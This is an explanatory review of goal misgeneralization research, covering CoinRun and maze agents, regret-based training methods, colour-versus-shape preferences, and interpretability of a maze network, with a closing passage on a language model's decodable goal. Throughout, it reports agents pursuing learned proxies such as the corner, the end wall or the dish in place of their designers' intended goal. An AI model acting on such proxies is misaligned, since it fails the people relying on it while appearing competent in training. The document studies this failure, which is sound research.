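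The most likely reason for the difference is what the agents see. The CoinRun image is centred on the character, so a coin a third of the way along looks much like a coin near the end. An agent that has learned to go to the coin in one place will tend to do so in the other. The maze image shows the whole maze in a fixed frame, so the network can learn to respond to cheese in the top right without learning to respond to it elsewhere. Training a maze agent on images centred on the mouse would test this explanation. Shah and colleagues' agents also differed in other ways, such as having a memory, which could have contributed to the difference.

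### Choosing training levels by regret

Adding levels where the coin has been moved works only if the designer knows to move the coin. Shah and colleagues call this the main difficulty with more varied training, since designers would have to anticipate every kind of variation that matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that automatically give more training time to the rare levels where the agent does badly.

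They measure how badly by regret, which is the best return that any policy could get in a level minus the return that the agent gets:

regret(π, level) = max *V*(π′, level) − *V*(π, level)

Here *V* is the expected discounted reward, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 and is 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step. The best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no policy can get any reward, so the regret is zero.

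Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If 1% of the mazes have moved cheese, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the attainable return. Training that stops within 1% of the best average can therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their result shows only that the bad outcome is possible. In CoinRun, the agents mostly learned to pursue the coin even though ignoring it would have reduced their return by less than 1%.

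Minimax regret judges a policy by its regret on the worst possible mix of levels. For the corner-seeking mouse, that mix contains only mazes with moved cheese, where it loses nearly everything. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels. A policy that sees the whole maze could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the minimum is zero, and a worst-case regret of ε limits the regret everywhere else. (The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun.)

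No one can compute the worst mix exactly, so the practical methods approximate it:

1. The algorithm generates mazes from the ordinary training mix and runs the current agent in them.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each maze and keeps a store of 4,096 mazes, favouring those with high regret.
3. It trains the agent on mazes from the store and updates the estimates.
4. In a more advanced method called ACCEL, it also makes altered copies of the stored mazes by changing walls or the mouse's starting square, and keeps the copies with high regret.

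The researchers estimated regret in two ways. For a general-purpose estimate, they used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze as the best possible return. For an exact value, they computed the best possible return with a shortest-path algorithm, which is practical only in simple games.

In the corner maze, standard training produced corner-seeking agents unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of the mazes did, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes to run, compared with 40 for standard training.

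The improvement very likely came from which mazes the methods selected. The researchers recorded these selections, and mazes with moved cheese were far more common in them than in the original mix.

### Where selecting by regret fails

An algorithm can't select levels that it never generates, so when no training maze had moved cheese, only ACCEL succeeded, and only when the researchers let its alterations move the cheese. When some training mazes did have moved cheese, every method except ACCEL with exact regret still had a threshold share below which its agents went to the corner instead of the cheese. Some of the more successful agents also missed the cheese in a few positions when the researchers moved it around a single maze.

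Selecting training levels with a poor estimate of regret can be worse than not selecting them at all. In an environment called Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key per chest. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the agent should collect every key. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and agents waste time on keys they don't need. ACCEL with the general-purpose estimate did worse here than standard training. The agent seldom got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low. These levels therefore appeared to have little regret, even though they would have corrected the agent.

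Selecting mazes for low return instead of high regret doesn't work either. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents then failed even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

All these methods also need a correct reward in the unusual levels. That is easy to provide when a program tracks the cheese's position, but a designer may not have specified the right reward for a situation they didn't anticipate.

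### Proxies that are easier to learn

When no training levels are informative, the network learns the proxy, and the share of informative levels doesn't explain why. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the network can detect it more easily or because the agent encounters it more often. For example, an agent trained to open chests must collect a key before opening each one.

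Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ease of detection almost directly. In another maze, the cheese lies on a dish at a random position during ordinary training, so the agent can't rely on location to find it. The agent receives a stack of grids instead of a colour picture, and each grid marks the position of one kind of object. When one grid marked the dish and one the cheese, standard training produced agents that pursued the cheese fairly reliably, even if few mazes separated the two objects. When the researchers marked the dish in several identical grids, the agents became much more likely to pursue the dish. The copies add no information, so they can only favour the dish by making it easier for the network to learn to respond to it.

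Longer training partly corrected the pursuit of the dish. When the cheese and the dish were apart in 0.1% of mazes, agents trained beyond 200 million steps gradually stopped pursuing the dish. When they were apart in a smaller share of mazes, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that fits their training, because a simpler goal puts fewer constraints on the network's parameters and so more settings of the parameters produce it. In a space of three parameters, for example, one constraint leaves a surface of solutions, while two leave only a line. The post reports no experiments. Its CoinRun example compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is bound to be more complex. A fairer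 comparison would be between "go to the end" and "pick up the coin", and it isn't obvious which of those is simpler.

A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity. The dish experiments are compatible with both ideas, but longer training slowly corrected the agents' behaviour. This favours the commenter's idea, since the agents seem to learn about the dish early and about the cheese later.

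### A choice between colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test with no location cue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted, because the goals "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" fit the training equally well.

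Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They conclude that the agents detect their target through one colour channel of the image (red, green or blue), and that the choice of channel is arbitrary.

This could produce the 89% because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent that detects its target by green brightness gets a signal from the yellow gem and none from the red line. It will seem to prefer colour to shape, although it may not register the line as a possible target. An agent that relies on red brightness gets a signal from both objects and could choose differently.

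Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the preference can change when they repeat training with a different random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and other random parts of training. Langosco and colleagues describe their results as consistent across several seeds, but so few runs could easily miss such variation. The 89% is therefore good evidence about the agents they tested, but it only weakly supports the claim that reinforcement learning favours colour.

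### What 108 agents prefer

Brown and Young studied colour and shape on a larger scale and found that shape usually matters more. They trained 12 agents in 8 by 8 mazes, each to reach a different object, covering every combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

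The 276 pairs of test objects described earlier included a new colour and two new shapes. The fitted scores predicted the agents' choices with 89.73% accuracy. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, so the consistency of their choices is notable.

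The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. Crosses had the strongest effect on what agents pursued later, and black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. Agents didn't always favor shape over color. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.

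Agents also kept preferences learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, later training strengthened the preference for that feature and limited learning of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new object by its color, so it had little need to learn about the shape. For the same reason, reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could change the result considerably.

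### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a list of its training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the rest are 0.
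2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, *w*, all with the same starting value.
3. Compute the value of an object as *v* = φ · *Sw*. The table *S*, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.
4. Convert the goal's value into a probability of reaching it, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)).
5. Adjust *w* in 100 small steps to increase *p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The added term keeps the agent from becoming certain of success.
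6. If the agent had a second training goal, continue from the current *w* with that goal.
7. For a test with objects A and B, make the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither proportional to *e*^(*v*_A), *e*^(*v*_B) and 1.

An outer loop adjusts *S*, τ and the starting value until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. This takes only 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

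If a stage of training runs to completion, the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so this value is 1.43, which means an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Training adds the difference between the goal's current value and 1.43, split among the goal's features, with more going to those the agent learns faster.

The table applies this to the red diamond and the red cross, using the fitted numbers. For simplicity, *w* starts at zero and each stage runs to completion.

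| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| Diamond | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Cross | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

When training on the red cross begins, the first agent already values it at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so only 0.83 is missing. The value of the cross rises less than it would in an untrained agent, the value of red rises, and the value of diamonds hardly changes because training on red crosses gives the agent no reason to unlearn it. The real agents showed the same patterns.

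The next table compares the method with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones for agents left out of the fitting. Accuracy is how often each version, fitted to all the agents, correctly predicts which of two objects an agent reaches more often.

| Version | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 78.6% |
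| No effects of one feature on another | 0.179 | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 71.7% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

Brown and Young emphasise a higher accuracy, 87.71%, which they calculated with "neither" included as an outcome. The 79.0% seems fairer to compare with the 89.73% for the fitted scores, because both cover only the choice between two objects. Training history therefore predicts an agent's preferences well, but not as well as watching some of its choices.

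A stronger test applies the method to a kind of training it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one training goal, its loss on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of the equal-probability baseline.

The comparison also shows that an agent's earlier goals matter a great deal, but their order usually has little effect. Ignoring the earlier stage lowers accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for ignoring the order. Order may still matter for particular pairs of goals, and the researchers suspect that their model doesn't fully capture its effects.

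### Why colour won in one experiment and shape in the other

The results disagree partly because Langosco and colleagues tested one pair of objects, while Brown and Young averaged over many. One of Brown and Young's agents, the one trained on a red diamond, also went mainly by colour. Which feature an agent follows depends on the particular colour and shape.

Yellow and the red line both use the red channel, while the red, green and blue in Brown and Young's mazes each use a separate one. This matters if agents rely on colour channels, because a detector tied to one channel would not respond to the other two colours in those mazes.

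Image size probably also affects which goal is learned. The Procgen maze fits up to 25 squares across a 64-pixel image, which leaves about two and a half pixels for each square. At that size, a gem and a diagonal line are hard to tell apart by shape, but their colours are still clear. In the 8 by 8 mazes, each object occupies a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so its shape is much easier to detect.

The networks also differed, with 15 convolutional layers in one and three in the other. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks to rely on shape, but the earlier agent was also a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Averaging over many agents makes up for some of this, but the preference of any single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond, could be due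 to chance in its seed.

Training the same network on the yellow line at both image sizes, with many seeds for each, would show how much of the difference comes from how visible the shape is.

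## Do these tests reveal a goal, or only perception and habit?

Researchers who agree about what the CoinRun and maze agents do can still disagree about whether the agents have goals. Having a goal might only require that the goal predicts the agent's behaviour, or it might also require that the network contains something that represents the goal and drives the agent towards it.

### A goal as the best explanation of behaviour

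Langosco and colleagues take the less demanding view. They call the reward that an agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective, whatever happens inside the network. They say their work doesn't address whether the network has learned to run its own optimisation process (called mesa-optimization in AI safety), and that goal misgeneralization can occur without one.

This view needs a rule for deciding when an agent appears to optimise anything. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run. In the "agent" explanation, the run comes from a policy that pursues some reward function *R*. In the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule *d* that turns each observation into an action. Nobody knows in advance which *R* or *d* is the right one, so each explanation averages over all the candidates:

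*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*), summed over all *R*

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × prior(*d*), summed over all *d*

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and *p*_agent exceeds *p*_device on average. Candidate goals can then be ranked by *p*(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*).

Laurent Orseau, who with colleagues had proposed the comparison in 2018, tried the definition in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. Each accessible square had the same prior probability of being the goal. A device could see only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both explanations allowed for some random moves. The researchers constructed the trajectories to imitate four kinds of behaviour, instead of taking them from a trained network.

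| Constructed behaviour | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better explanation. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "agent" for the random steps is 1/(1 + *e*^(72 − 69)) = 1/(1 + *e*³), or about 4.7%. The paper prints 6.7%, which corresponds to a difference of 2.63 rather than 3. Rounding can explain this, because the unrounded difference could be between 2 and 4.

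The 69 comes from runs of up to 50 random steps. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, so the device explanation does no better here than uniform guessing. The experiment shows that the definition can distinguish purposeful paths from aimless wandering, but none of the four behaviours is a competent habit, such as running right and jumping over obstacles.

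Suppose an agent walks right along an empty corridor of 20 squares. Under the gridworld's priors, one goal in 20 (the far end) predicts every step, but so does one device in four, because the device only has to respond to an empty square by going right. The device explanation is therefore about five times as likely, which leaves a probability of about 17% for "agent". A CoinRun policy that simply moves right might therefore fail the paper's own formal test for goal misgeneralization.

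The result reverses if devices can observe more. A device that receives the whole CoinRun image almost never gets the same observation twice, and with a uniform prior over devices, each of the 15 button combinations is equally likely for every new image. Almost any regularity in the agent's play would then favour the agent explanation. The definition therefore can't classify the CoinRun agent until someone decides how much a device can observe.

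The maze agents are an easier case. The second row of the table is designed to resemble them, and modelling an agent as a device that sees one square ahead predicts a winding route to the corner poorly. But Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only in the gridworld, not for CoinRun or the Procgen maze. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The judgement that the trained agents act in a goal-directed way comes from watching them play.

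### Several goals, each active in its own context

No single objective fits the behaviour of the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. Features of a maze predict whether the agent gets the cheese, so Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals".

Peli Grietzer contrasts this with a description in which the agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts both for delay. Only walking distances would affect such an agent's choices, so any effect of straight-line distance is evidence against this description. Two problems weaken this argument. The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese matters is thin, and Grietzer's own sketch of a single goal could explain the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

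Grietzer has two further reasons for preferring several goals. Grietzer suspects that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which a fixed goal wouldn't allow. Even if the priorities are stable, the single goal that fits them might be so contrived that separate influences describe the agent more compactly. Both reasons are reasonable, but Grietzer presents them as hypotheses, and nobody seems to have fitted both kinds of description to the same runs and compared their predictions. The first commenter under the post predicted that the single-goal description would prove better as agents improved at their tasks.

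### The forecasts

Before publishing its results, the team invited readers to predict them. Alex Turner (username TurnTrout) described the network's training and posted a questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The table gives some of the answers, with one percentage per reader. The questions' wording varied slightly between versions.

| Forecast | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
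|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | This is roughly what the team concluded. |
| An edit can reduce cheese-getting by 90% and mostly spare trips to the corner | 50%, 66%, 70% | Probably true. Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. |
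| Editing at most 0.1% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places | 10%, 20%, 20%, 60%, 62% | Partly true. Editing one activation often works, but distant places resist. |
| The network has a single objective that it plans over | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | No test has settled this. |

The readers were mostly right that the team would find two influences, but most underestimated how easy it would be to redirect the mouse. One reader was 75% confident that editing fewer than 10% of the activations could not get the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time. Turner roughly guessed that the success rates were 50% and 14%, so the forecast was right about only one corner.

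The forecasts about distance were less successful. One reader was most confident, at 92%, that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was fewer steps from the corner, with other factors held fixed. In Mini and colleagues' regression on six distances, the coefficient for this distance had the opposite sign to the forecast, and they don't interpret it. The same reader gave 90% to the equivalent forecast for straight-line distance, which was the most useful single predictor in the final model. Another reader expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and walking distance not to, but the edited mazes give much better evidence for an effect of walking distance than of straight-line distance.

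These results are weak evidence on whether the agent has several goals. For the first question, readers had to predict what the researchers would conclude, and one declined to give a number, telling them to conclude what they wanted. The forecasts about edits don't separate the hypotheses either, because an agent with one goal and unreliable perception might respond to the edits in the same way as an agent with several goals. Another reader suggested writing forecasts in the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this", because otherwise people can explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumption. TurnTrout promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, so there is no way to check whether the theory of several goals helped the team predict better than its readers.

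### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a motive?

One forecaster anticipated the main objection to the team's interpretation. When asked whether some influences on the mouse's decisions would be stored in an easily readable form, the forecaster gave a probability of about 99% if detecting the cheese in the early layers counted, but 15% if the influence had to appear just before the final layers.

A reader of the post by Turner and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when the channel might only encode where the cheese is. Moving the pin on a hungry traveller's map changes where the traveller walks without changing the hunger. The same objection applies to the edits that send the mouse to a chosen place, which would work equally well if they gave the network a false belief about where the cheese is.

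Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as part of changing its "cheese-seeking motivation", Turner's shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so it's unsurprising if one of them looks like a record of the cheese's position.

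The reader accepted this but argued that editing beliefs is a poor way to control a more capable agent, because nobody can reliably predict how a changed belief will affect the behaviour of an agent that makes complicated plans. Turner agreed, so the two seem to agree about what channel 55 does and disagree mainly about what to call it.

The distinction is still testable, because a motive can change while a belief stays the same. In this network's training, cheese was always worth reaching, so a signal for "the cheese is here" and a signal for "go here" would always have appeared together. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, but inside the network. To separate the two signals, a researcher could train a network in mazes where the colour of the walls determines whether cheese earns a reward or a penalty. A channel that holds a belief should mark the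 cheese the same way under both colours, while one that holds a motive should change with the colour.

The edit to look for in the existing network would make the mouse ignore cheese everywhere but leave the cheese's position readable from the later layers. Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't do this, since its effect is mostly like hiding the cheese in one place.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* provides some evidence that detection and pursuit come apart in this network. Its author trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact about the maze from a layer's activations. In mazes without walls, the probes detected whether cheese was present perfectly in most layers and with about 90% accuracy at the action outputs, wherever the mouse was. In the layer that contains channel 55, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. (These mazes were 15 by 15 squares, small enough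 in the image for one central activation to respond to cheese almost anywhere in them.)

Distant cheese hardly changed the mouse's moves in these mazes, and it also affected the network's later layers less than nearby cheese did. The author measured how much the cheese changed each layer's activations as the mouse moved away from it along a diagonal. The effect hardly varied with distance in the early layers, but in the later ones it was largest next to the cheese and much smaller beyond about four squares.

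So, at least in these mazes, a failure to detect distant cheese doesn't explain why the mouse passes it up. If any part of this network should be called a motive, it probably comes after the channels that track the cheese, where the signal begins to depend on whether the cheese is close. The evidence is only correlational, because the author didn't edit anything in these layers. The layer most sensitive to the cheese's distance also feeds the critic, which estimates future reward, so some of that sensitivity may be related to that estimate rather than the choice of a move.

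### "Move right" as a habit

Another possibility is that the CoinRun agent has no represented goal, meaning that nothing in its network stands for a place or object it is trying to reach. Training may only have strengthened its tendency to press "right" when it sees typical CoinRun images, to jump over obstacles and to pause for monsters.

The behavioural view of goals doesn't exclude a habit of moving right. A reward function can reward every step to the right, and an agent with that habit will appear to optimise it. The goal and habit accounts also predict the same behaviour in most of the published tests, including the one with the passable wall, which the agent went through every time. Their predictions differ when moving right now prevents the agent from getting further right later.

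Suppose a wall too high to jump blocks the way right, but the agent can get over the wall by going a few steps back to the left and climbing a crate onto a platform. An agent that pursues the furthest point to the right should turn back and climb the crate, while an agent with a habit of pressing "right" should stay at the wall. For the test to be fair, the whole detour would have to fit in one image, because the agent has no memory. The detour would also have to be of a kind the agent never encountered in training, because training can turn a familiar detour into a habit too.

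If the agent stayed at the wall, it might be unable to work out the detour. A useful control would be to train another agent with randomly placed coins and put it in the same spot, with a coin visible beyond the wall. If that agent made the detour and the ordinary one didn't, lack of ability would be a less convincing explanation. Nobody seems to have reported a test like this.

One published observation slightly favours habit. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues describe keeps jumping against the solid end wall once it can go no further right. A habit would produce this behaviour. A goal of being as far right as possible would give the agent no reason to jump, though it is compatible with jumping, which carries no penalty.

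In Keys and Chests, the keys that the agent has collected appear as icons in the top-right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these icons and left the remaining chests closed. A learned response to anything that looks like a key would produce this behavior. A goal of collecting keys can also explain it, but only if the agent mistook the icons for keys in the maze.

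Researchers can make almost any goal hypothesis fit an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent also has a false belief. For instance, an agent that runs past the coin might want the coin but not recognise it. To test a goal hypothesis, researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the network detects, which is why the probes in the maze network are useful.

Some forecasters expected the maze agent to work by habit as well. One suggested that the network had filters that favour "up" and "right", pushing the mouse away from the bottom-left corner and towards the top-right. A habit that simple can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse also takes routes to the top-right corner that lead left or down.

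A richer habit, with a learned response to every kind of junction, is harder to rule out by watching the agent, because any network without memory maps images to moves. The best evidence against it comes from editing the network's activations. A single edit to channel 55 can send the mouse through the corridors to a different place, so the later layers evidently use the position of the channel's peak activation somewhat as they would use a destination. No published experiment has found an equivalent in a CoinRun network. For now, habit explains the CoinRun agent's behaviour at least as well as a represented goal does, and requires fewer assumptions about the network.

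### A readable goal in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the goal's location was easy to decode from a language model's activations but hard to connect to its choices. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in grids presented as text. A probe on one middle layer labelled the true goal square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, though it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. On the decoded maps, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal. But the prompt shows where the goal is, so the model might well encode the location even if it were told to avoid that square. To test whether the encoded information affects the moves, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the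 goal was somewhere else. Doing this at any one of three layers changed the move in 0 of 456 trials. Doing it at all layers together always changed the move, but that is close to showing the model the other grid. The stated goal also seemed not to be the only influence on the model's behaviour. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.
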